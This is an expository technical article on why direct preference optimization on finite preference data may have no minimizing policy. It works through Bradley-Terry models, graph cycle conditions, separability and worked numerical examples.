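# Why direct preference optimization on finite data may have no optimal policy

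## Preference data, the DPO loss and what counts as an optimum

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons. A judge marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. DPO needs only one loss function and a fixed dataset. When the same group trained models to summarize Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF at its best setting.

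*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) describes DPO as widely adopted for aligning language models, though its example models, which include Llama 3, Qwen2 and Mixtral, date from 2023 and 2024.

On a finite dataset, the DPO loss often has no minimum that a language model can reach, so training can always lower it a little further. Whether this counts as having no optimum or a bad one depends on which probability distributions one allows as policies. The problem arises from a step in the derivation that replaces true preference probabilities with observed labels.

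### Collecting comparisons

A language model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities. So for each prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$, called the policy.

In the standard method, developers start with a model fine-tuned on good demonstrations. They sample two responses to each prompt from it and ask human labellers which is better. Each answer yields a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. The starting model, kept frozen, also serves as the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which the trained policy should stay close to.

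In practice, researchers don't always follow the recipe. For their dialogue experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a public set of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, each ending in a pair of responses from an unknown language model. Because no suitable starting model was available, they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference. In another experiment, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to judge all six pairs among the four. Even these pairs cover only four of the astronomical number of possible continuations of each opening.

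Labels are also scarce. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that a preference dataset typically has one annotation per pair, or at most a few, while the policy may have billions of parameters.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into something a model can learn from, one needs an assumption about how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952 that also underlies chess ratings. It gives every response a hidden numerical reward $r^*(x, y)$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

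$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Only the difference matters, so adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. And as long as the rewards are finite, the probability never reaches 0 or 1.

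For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, $y_w$, $y_l$ and $y_u$. A labeller compared $y_w$ with $y_l$ and chose $y_w$. Nobody has compared $y_u$ with anything, so it is unlabelled. The reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3. Suppose also that the hidden rewards are $\log 3$ for $y_w$, $0$ for $y_l$ and $\log 2$ for $y_u$. Then judges prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability 3/4, $y_w$ to $y_u$ with probability 3/5, and $y_u$ to $y_l$ with probability 2/3.

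### The reward objective and its solution

If the rewards were known, what should the policy be? Simply putting all probability on the highest-rewarded response would be a poor answer, because a reward model learned from data is trustworthy only for responses like those it was fitted on, and because a model that always gives the same reply is not much use. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

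$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, measures how far $\pi$ is from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

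This problem has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a rearrangement. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The number $Z(x)$, the normalizing constant or partition function, is there to make the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this in place of the reward, and the objective becomes

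$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second reaches its maximum, zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. So with finite rewards on a finite set of responses, the reward objective has exactly one optimal policy, and that policy gives every response a positive probability if the reference model does. DPO's problems on finite data therefore do not come from this objective.

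In the example with $\beta = 1$, the constant is $Z = (3 + 1 + 2)/3 = 2$, and the best policy gives $y_w$ a probability of 1/2, $y_l$ 1/6 and $y_u$ 1/3. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty for departing from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the best policy for the same rewards would give $y_w$ a probability of about 98%.

### From the objective to the loss

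RLHF first estimates $r$, then searches for $\pi^*$ by reinforcement learning. DPO instead inverts the formula for $\pi^*$ to express the reward in terms of the best policy, up to the term $\beta \log Z(x)$. This allows the preference probabilities to be written in terms of the policy, without a reward model.

The obstacle is $Z(x)$, a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Nobody can compute it for a real language model. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference of two rewards, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the same $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in each and drops out on subtraction:

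$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}.$$

Now replace $\pi^*$, which is unknown, with a policy $\pi$ that one can train. The quantity

$$\hat r_\pi(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is the implicit reward of the policy, and the difference $\hat r_\pi(x,y_w) - \hat r_\pi(x,y_l)$ is its preference gap on a labelled pair. According to the Bradley-Terry model, a judge whose rewards were the implicit ones would choose $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$. Maximum likelihood then picks the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable, which means minimizing the average of the negative logarithm:

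$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

In the example, the best policy has implicit rewards of about 0.405 for $y_w$, −0.693 for $y_l$ and 0 for $y_u$. Each is $\log Z = \log 2$ below the hidden reward, so the gap between $y_w$ and $y_l$ is $\log 3$ for both the implicit and hidden rewards. Because $\log Z$ cancels, the loss depends on the policy only through ratios between response probabilities, which can leave the absolute probabilities undetermined.

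Rafailov and colleagues proved that representing rewards by policies loses no generality, provided that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. If we group together all reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt, each group contains exactly one function of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. To prove uniqueness, they suppose that two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have implicit rewards differing by $f(x)$. Then $\pi'$ equals $\pi$ times the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ on every response. Since each policy's probabilities sum to one, the factor is 1 and the policies are the same.

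### Population loss and sample-based loss

The expectation in the DPO loss can be taken over the true preferences of judges or over the labels actually collected, and most of the trouble comes from this ambiguity. Guo and colleagues separate the two cases and mark the loss computed from samples with a hat.

Fix one prompt and number its responses. Let $w_{ij}$ be the frequency with which responses $i$ and $j$ come up for comparison, $p_{ij}$ the probability that a judge prefers $i$, and $\Delta_{ij}$ the implicit reward of $i$ minus that of $j$. For a dataset of $n$ labelled pairs, let $\hat w_{ij}$ be the share of the dataset that compares $i$ with $j$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ the fraction of those labels that favour $i$. The two losses are

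$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{population:} \quad \mathcal{L}(\pi) &= -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\big[\,p_{ij} \log \sigma(\Delta_{ij}) + (1 - p_{ij}) \log \sigma(-\Delta_{ij})\,\big] \\
\text{sample-based:} \quad \widehat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) &= -\sum_{i<j} \hat w_{ij}\,\big[\,\hat p_{ij} \log \sigma(\Delta_{ij}) + (1 - \hat p_{ij}) \log \sigma(-\Delta_{ij})\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line is the usual average of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over the $n$ pairs, with equal comparisons grouped together. (Guo and colleagues write the population loss with a single term inside the expectation and let each pair occur in both orders, which halves the value but does not change the minimizers.) Only the sample-based loss can be computed, because nobody knows the true $p_{ij}$.

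Written this way, the losses look alike, but the numbers in them can be very different. If all three pairs in the example come up equally often, the population loss has three terms, with preference probabilities 3/4, 3/5 and 2/3. The sample-based loss has one term, for $y_w$ and $y_l$. Its estimated probability is 1 rather than 3/4, because the judge was asked only once and picked $y_w$.

### A case with exactly one best policy

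Exactly one policy minimizes the population loss if the prompt has finitely many responses, every pair has a positive weight $w_{ij}$, and every $p_{ij}$ lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Look at a single pair first. If its gap is $d$ and its preference probability $p$, its contribution, apart from the weight, simplifies to

$$\ell(d) = \log(1 + e^{-d}) + (1-p)\,d.$$

The second derivative is $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$, which is positive, so the curve bends upwards everywhere. Its slope approaches $1-p$ far to the right and $-p$ far to the left, so it has exactly one minimum. If $p$ were exactly 1, the slope on the right would approach zero, and the curve would keep falling towards zero without reaching a minimum.

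To consider all the pairs together, shift the implicit rewards so that response 1 has reward 0, which doesn't change any gap. If any other reward then goes to plus or minus infinity, so does its gap with response 1, and because that pair has positive weight, the loss goes to infinity. The search can therefore stay inside a closed and bounded region, where a continuous function always has a lowest value. If two different sets of rewards both reached that value, they would differ in at least one gap with response 1. Because the curve for that pair bends upwards, the point midway between them would have a lower loss than either, which is impossible. So there is one best set of rewards and, after normalization, one best policy. Fisch and colleagues use the same normalization step in a proof about a squared loss, where policies that agree on every ratio cannot differ by an offset once the data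 cover all responses.

The argument so far does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. If that model holds, the policy $\pi^*$ that solves the reward objective also minimizes the DPO loss. The slope of $\ell$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, which is zero where $\sigma(d) = p$. Under Bradley-Terry, this happens when the gap $d$ equals the difference of the hidden rewards. The policy $\pi^*$ has exactly these gaps on all pairs at once, so it minimizes each term of the loss and therefore the sum. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state this as a proposition in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, and note that parts of it go back to earlier work. They also show that the minimizer is no longer unique once some responses lie outside the data.

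In the example, the minimizer is again (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), in the order $y_w$, $y_l$, $y_u$. Its loss is about 0.624, compared with 0.693 for the reference model. The loss stays above zero, as expected, because judges who disagree are not perfectly predictable.

If Bradley-Terry is false, the minimizer still exists but cannot match every preference probability. Suppose judges prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, $y_l$ to $y_u$ and $y_u$ to $y_w$, each with probability 3/4. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. If the three pairs have equal weight, the unique minimizer is the reference model, with every gap at zero.

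### Infimum, minimum and the choice of policies

The infimum of a function is the largest number that none of its values falls below. If some allowed input gives exactly that number, the function attains its minimum, and that input is a minimizer. The function $e^{-z}$ over the real numbers has infimum 0 but no minimum, because its values get arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it.

The sample-based loss of the example behaves in the same way. With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$ it is

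$$\widehat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) = \log\left(1 + \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi(y_w)}\right),$$

and one can lower it by draining probability from $y_l$. In the sequence below, $y_w$ always receives twice as much probability as $y_u$, apart from the first row, where the policy equals the reference model.

| $\pi(y_w)$ | $\pi(y_l)$ | $\pi(y_u)$ | Preference gap | Sample-based loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.693 |
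| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.79 | 0.154 |
| 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 4.19 | 0.0150 |
| 0.666 | 0.001 | 0.333 | 6.50 | 0.0015 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | infinite | 0 |

Whether the last row counts as an optimum depends on how we define the set of policies and the loss on its boundary. A language model computes its token probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each token and divides by the total. Exponentials of finite numbers are positive, so no response gets a probability of exactly zero. The policies that give every response a positive probability form an open set, meaning one that doesn't include its boundary. On this set the loss has infimum 0, but no policy attains it, and the last row is only a limit. The closed set also includes the boundary, which consists of the distributions that give at least one response zero probability. If we allow the gap to be infinite there and set the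 loss to its limiting value, the last row is a minimizer.

This is why papers on the same loss can seem to contradict each other. Guo and colleagues work on the open set, so they treat the existence of an optimal solution as something that needs proof. They show, for a modified version of the loss, that if no optimum exists, some sequence of policies approaches the boundary while the loss keeps falling. The proof requires only that the loss be continuous on the open set, so it also applies to ordinary DPO, and the table shows such a sequence.

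Fisch and colleagues, by contrast, describe "global minimizers" of the loss. They assume that no response occurs in more than one pair and that each response has its own adjustable parameter. A policy is then a global minimizer if and only if it gives every rejected response probability zero and every preferred response some positive probability. In the example, (2/3, 0, 1/3) is a global minimizer, and so is a policy that gives $y_w$ one per cent and $y_u$ the remaining ninety-nine. This is why such optima are called degenerate. The loss is still undefined at one corner of the closed set, where $y_w$ and $y_l$ both have probability zero, because the ratio in the loss is then 0/0.

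The two descriptions rest on the same mathematics. For a softmax model, the open set and the phrase "no optimal policy" are accurate, while the closed set is useful for listing the limits that training may be approaching. The choice makes no difference for the population loss in the previous case. A policy that gives some responses zero probability and others positive probability has an infinite gap on at least one covered pair. Judges sometimes prefer the zero-probability response in that pair, so the policy's loss is infinite.

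Raising $\beta$ does not restore a minimum. With the single label of the example, the loss for a general $\beta$ is $\log\big(1 + (\pi(y_l)/\pi(y_w))^{\beta}\big)$, and its infimum is 0 for every positive $\beta$. Fisch and colleagues likewise find, in their setting, that $\beta$ can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change the limit. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as built into the DPO loss through the reference model. This description is fair for the population loss, because its minimizer under Bradley-Terry is the solution of the KL-penalized objective.

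## When the loss has a minimum and when it does not

### One labelled pair

For a single labelled pair with preference gap $d$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, which keeps falling as the gap widens. With the uniform reference model of the example, $d$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$, which gives these values:

| $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ | Loss at $\beta = 1$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.1$ |
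|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.0953 | 0.585 |
| 100 | 0.00995 | 0.489 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.406 |

At $\beta = 1$, once the ratio is large, each tenfold increase in it cuts the loss to about a tenth, and no finite ratio brings the loss to zero. At $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls far more slowly, reaching 0.0953 at a ratio of $10^{10}$ and 0.0010 at $10^{30}$.

The loss is the same function of the gap for every $\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ only means that the policy must be more extreme to produce the same gap.

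### When the judges agree

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to unanimous preferences. Suppose every judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, so that the true preference probability is 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of 1 only if the difference in rewards is infinite, so even the population loss has no minimum. With an infinite difference, the formula for the best policy gives $y'$ a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is.

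A penalty of fixed strength restrains the policy less as the judges come closer to agreement. If they prefer $y$ to the other response with probability $p$, the best policy multiplies the ratio of the reference model's probabilities for the two responses by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, this factor is 4 for an 80% preference and 99 for a 99% preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is about a million for 80% and about $9 \times 10^{19}$ for 99%.

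Azar and colleagues explain this by rewriting the objective to show that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of winning a comparison, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, minus the KL penalty. The log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 90% adds 2.20 to them, and raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 2.40, although the second step is only 9 percentage points, compared with 40 for the first. Their proposed alternative, identity preference optimization, replaces the log-odds with a bounded quantity.

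The sample-based loss contains only the labels that judges happened to give, and these can all agree even when the population of judges is divided. Real judges are rarely unanimous, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) assumes that every true preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, but that assumption concerns the population.

Azar and colleagues point out that when the true preference is 80%, a handful of labels may well show a preference of 100%. With three independent labels, the chance that all three agree is $0.8^3 + 0.2^3 = 0.52$, which includes a 0.8% chance that they all favour the less popular response. The chance of full agreement is 100% with one label, 33% with five, 11% with ten, and 1.2% with twenty.

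For a large dataset, the relevant probability is that at least one pair comes out one-sided. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) bounds this probability by adding up the same expression over all pairs. For 1,000 pairs with an 80% preference each, the bound falls below 5% only at about 45 labels per pair. Preference datasets usually have one label per pair, or a few at most, so one-sided pairs are the norm.

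### From separate pairs to a graph of labels

When a dataset has many pairs, the simplest arrangement is the one Fisch and colleagues assume, in which the pairs are disjoint. No two pairs share a response, so each gap can change without affecting the others, and the loss splits into separate one-pair problems. This is how they derive an infinite gap on every pair in their Proposition 1.

Once pairs share responses, the gaps constrain one another. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three gaps add up to zero, so they cannot all grow.

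The general condition depends on a graph for each prompt. Each response is a point, and each label is an arrow from the preferred response to the rejected one. A directed cycle is a route that follows the arrows back to its starting point. If each response has its own free parameter, the sample-based loss attains a minimum exactly when every arrow lies on a directed cycle. Two opposite labels on the same pair of responses form such a cycle.

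The proof needs only elementary steps. Write $r_i$ for the implicit reward of response $i$, up to a constant that all responses share. These rewards can take any real values, because the policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\,e^{r_i/\beta}$ has exactly the gaps $r_i - r_j$. Up to division by the number of labels, the loss is

$$\sum_{i \to j} \log\big(1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}\big),$$

with one term for each arrow.

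Suppose first that some arrow $a \to b$ lies on no cycle. Let $S$ consist of $b$ and every response reachable from $b$ by following arrows. Then $a$ is not in $S$, since a route from $b$ to $a$ would complete a cycle. No arrow leads out of $S$, because the response at its head would also be reachable from $b$. Lowering the rewards of all responses in $S$ by the same amount therefore widens the gap on every arrow into $S$, including $a \to b$, and leaves the gap on every other arrow unchanged. Starting from any policy, this change lowers the loss, so no policy can be a minimizer.

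Suppose that every arrow lies on a cycle and there are $N$ labels. At the reference model every gap is zero and the loss is $N \log 2$, so no policy with a higher loss can be a minimum. For the remaining policies, no single term exceeds $N \log 2$, because all terms are positive. Hence no gap is below $-M$, where $M = \log(2^N - 1)$. The gaps around a cycle add up to zero, because each reward enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On a cycle of $k$ arrows, each gap is therefore minus the sum of the other $k-1$ gaps, and so at most $(k-1)M$. The remaining combinations of gaps thus form a closed and bounded set, and the loss has a minimum on it because it is continuous. The minimizing gaps are unique because each term is strictly convex in its gap.

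Statisticians have long known this result in a slightly different form. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, give the version that Ford published in 1957, with sports teams in place of responses. Finite estimates of all the teams' strengths exist if and only if, however one divides the teams into two groups, each group has won at least one game against the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states this as a condition on the graph, which must be strongly connected, meaning that one can follow the arrows from any point to any other. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo (1929) as well as Ford, and stresses that the condition can fail even when the comparisons link all the competitors, because the direction of the arrows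 matters.

Ford's condition guarantees that the loss has a unique minimum, so it fails whenever a response has no labels, like $y_u$ in the example. The cycle condition is weaker and concerns only whether a minimum exists. If some judges had preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ and others $y_l$ to $y_w$, the loss would have a minimum, but many policies would attain it because the loss would not determine the probability of $y_u$.

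### Four small datasets

In the cases below, the third response sometimes has labels too, so A, B and C stand for $y_w$, $y_l$ and $y_u$. The reference model is still uniform.

In the original example, A beats B once. The graph has one arrow and no path back, so the loss approaches zero without reaching it.

If a second label is added, in which B beats C, there is still no cycle. If A has an implicit reward of $t$, B of 0 and C of $-t$, up to a shared constant, both gaps equal $t$ and the average loss is $\log(1+e^{-t})$. At $t = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.0067 and A has a probability of 99.3%. Unlike with disjoint pairs, allowing zero probabilities does not supply a minimizer for this chain. An infinite gap between A and B requires B to have probability zero. C would then also need probability zero, which makes the ratio between B and C 0/0. Fisch and colleagues' assumption rules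 this case out because B belongs to two pairs.

A third label, in which C beats A, closes the cycle, so the three gaps add up to zero. Because the loss is a convex function of the gap, the average loss over the three labels cannot be lower than $\log 2$, the loss at the average gap of zero. The reference model has this loss, so it is the minimizer. Adding the third label therefore gives the loss a minimum, but the policy that attains it reflects none of the preferences in the labels.

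Finally, suppose four judges compare A with B, and three choose A while one chooses B. The arrows run both ways, and the loss has its minimum where $\sigma(d) = 3/4$, at a gap of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. At $\beta = 1$ the policy makes A three times as probable as B. At the default of $\beta = 0.1$, the same gap requires a ratio of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$. So even when the loss has a minimum, the policy there can be extreme. This one is based on only four labels, and four judges with no preference between A and B would split three to one, in one direction or the other, half the time.

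Datasets can also be mixed. If we add a label in which B beats C to the four labels on A and B, the arrows between A and B form a cycle, but the arrow from B to C is not part of one. The total loss has an infimum of about 2.25, all of it from the disagreement about A and B. No policy attains this infimum because the term for B and C is always positive, so a loss can have an infimum above zero and still have no minimum.

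The loss can have a minimum only if every response has won at least once and lost at least once. Butler and Whelan note that at the maximum of the likelihood, each team's actual number of wins equals the number the fitted model predicts. A response that won all its comparisons can never satisfy this equation, because the model always predicts slightly fewer wins. But a win and a loss for every response do not guarantee a minimum. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, C and D have each beaten the other once, and A has also beaten C. All four have won and lost, but neither C nor D has beaten A or B, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two groups grows.

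The loss can have a minimum without wins in both directions on every compared pair. The three-way cycle has one, even though every pair in it is one-sided. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* uses the two-way condition, together with a connected graph, because it is sufficient and easy to bound.

### What kind of data satisfies the condition

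If a dataset has one labelled pair per prompt, each graph has only one arrow and so no cycle, unless a prompt recurs. The public Anthropic conversations used in many DPO experiments have this form, as does Guo and colleagues' version of UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback contains 64,000 instructions with four scored responses each. For each instruction, Guo and colleagues took the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one.

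Comparing all six pairs among the four responses would still have left the loss without a minimum. When labels come from comparing numerical scores, every arrow runs from a higher score to a lower one, so no path of arrows can return to its starting point. The same is true of the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, in which a sentiment classifier ranked the continuations. If each response has its own free parameter, the loss therefore has no minimum on data from an automated judge that applies a fixed scoring rule, however many comparisons the judge makes. The loss can have a minimum when the data come from human judges who contradict one another.

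One can test a dataset before training. Butler and Whelan compute which points of the graph can be reached from which others, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of competitors, and then classify each pair of competitors by the routes between them. If routes run in both directions, the fitted probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a route runs in only one direction, the fitted probability that the competitor at its start beats the one at its end is 1. If there is no route in either direction, the data leave the probability arbitrary. They recommend running this test first, because when an iterative fitting procedure reaches its step limit, the usual reason is that some estimate is infinite.

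### Shared parameters and separable data

So far each response has had its own parameter. A real language model uses the same weights for all responses to all prompts, so a change that widens one gap may narrow another.

The simplest policies with shared parameters are log-linear. They describe each response by a fixed vector of features $\phi(x,y)$ and set $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$. If the reference model has the same form, with parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the normalizing constants cancel and the gap for label $i$ is

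$$d_i = \beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}) \cdot z_i, \qquad z_i = \phi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \phi(x_i, y_{l,i}).$$

DPO then becomes logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* makes this reduction for log-linear policies. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO in general as logistic prediction of a label from the difference between two log-ratios.

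For logistic regression, Albert and Anderson (1984) worked out when finite estimates exist. In the terms used here, the data are separable if some direction of change $v$ in the parameters widens at least one gap and narrows none:

$$v \cdot z_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every label } i, \qquad v \cdot z_i > 0 \ \text{ for at least one.}$$

Moving along such a direction always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum on separable data. If no such direction exists, every change of parameters either leaves all the gaps unchanged or narrows at least one. The loss grows without limit along any direction that narrows a gap, so a minimum exists.

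Albert and Anderson distinguish complete separation, in which some direction widens every gap and the loss tends to zero, from quasi-complete separation, in which even the best direction leaves some gaps unchanged and the infimum of the loss stays above zero, as in the mixed dataset above. The cycle condition is a special case of theirs. When each response has its own parameter, lowering the rewards of the set $S$ in the proof is a separating direction.

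Sharing parameters can give the loss a minimum that it lacks when the parameters are free. Suppose a policy with a single parameter gives three responses A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. In the data, A beats B and B beats C, which had no minimum when the parameters were free. The gaps are now $2\beta\theta$ and $-\beta\theta$. Raising $\theta$ widens the first and narrows the second, and lowering it does the opposite, so the data are not separable. The loss has a minimum only because this policy class cannot fit both labels at once. At the minimum, $\beta\theta \approx 0.42$, and the policy's implicit rewards imply a probability of 0.70 that A beats B but only 0.40 that B beats C, which contradicts the second label.

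With log-linear policies, sharing parameters can create a minimum in this way but cannot remove one. Free parameters can produce any change in the responses' rewards that shared parameters can. So if no direction in the free parameters separates the data, no direction in the shared parameters does either. The loss therefore has a minimum under any log-linear policy when every arrow in the data lies on a cycle.

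With enough parameters, however, sharing makes no difference to data without contradictions. If the vectors $z_i$ are linearly independent, some $v$ satisfies $v \cdot z_i = 1$ for all labels, so the data are completely separable. Independence requires at least as many parameters as labels. A model with billions of parameters meets this requirement on a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs, but having enough parameters does not guarantee independence.

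The assumptions behind statistical guarantees for DPO can hide this issue. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* first assumes an oracle that solves the DPO problem exactly, and later analyses a form of gradient descent that projects the parameters back onto a fixed set after each step. On separable data, there is no exact solution for the oracle to return unless the parameters are confined to a bounded region. Results about the population loss also need caution. Kim and colleagues observe that its minimizers give positive probability to every response the data cover, if the reference model does. But the limiting policies for the sample-based loss often give some of these responses zero probability.

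### How far this carries over to neural networks

For neural networks, the separability condition is a guide to whether the loss has a minimum, but it does not prove it. The gap is not linear in the weights and the loss is not convex in them, so a direction that widens every gap near the current weights may narrow some gaps farther along that direction.

A language model does not become a log-linear policy over whole responses even if all its layers are fixed except a linear last one. The model normalizes its probabilities at every token. After two responses diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the normalizing constants no longer cancel. They do cancel in the simplified model that Fisch and colleagues analyse, which ignores word order and compares responses of equal length. In that model, a single pair is separable if the two responses use some word a different number of times.

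Even without linearity, the loss has no minimum if a network can fit all the labels with arbitrarily wide gaps. The infimum is then zero, but a softmax gives every response a positive probability, so every gap is finite and the loss is above zero for every setting of the weights. Such a fit requires labels without cycles and a sufficiently flexible network. If the network cannot fit the labels this way, its loss may or may not have a minimum, and the graph and the separability test are not enough to determine which.

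Strictly speaking, the loss always has a minimum on a computer, because weights stored with finite precision have only finitely many possible settings. But its location would depend on the number format as well as the preferences, so it is of little use as a definition of the best policy.

### A minimum in the wrong place

Too little flexibility causes a different problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the population loss, in effect infinite data from Bradley-Terry judges, for policies that cannot represent every reward function. It shows that DPO then picks, from the implicit rewards the policy class can express, those whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it is compared in the data. If the class can express the true rewards, DPO finds the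 right policy. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs are compared most often.

Their example uses the one-parameter policy above. The true rewards are 2 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, the reference model is uniform, and nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Judges tend to prefer A to C, so DPO raises $\theta$, which also makes B, the best response, less probable. With $\beta = 10$ and comparisons of A and C only, the minimizer is $\theta = 0.1$, and the expected reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. The drop is small because a large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference model, but reinforcement learning with the true rewards and the same penalty could never end with a lower expected reward than it started with.

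This loss has exactly one minimizer, and more labels would not change it. A missing minimum is nearly the opposite problem, since it comes from a flexible policy and too few contradictory labels. The two problems also need different remedies. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that it can represent rewards outside the policy class. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. But by the argument about shared parameters, this extra freedom can never make separable data non-separable, so on finite data something else has to keep the new variables and the gaps bounded.

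### Why a separate reward model fares better

The first stage of RLHF fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to preference labels by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This is the DPO loss with an explicit reward in place of the implicit one, so it has a minimum under the same condition on the graph, or on the features if the reward is linear in them.

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. That single label favours the first option with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27. Either way, the fitted reward difference between the first and third options is infinite, and if the label favours the third, the difference has the wrong sign. A policy that maximised the fitted reward would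 then choose the third option, whose true reward is 0.

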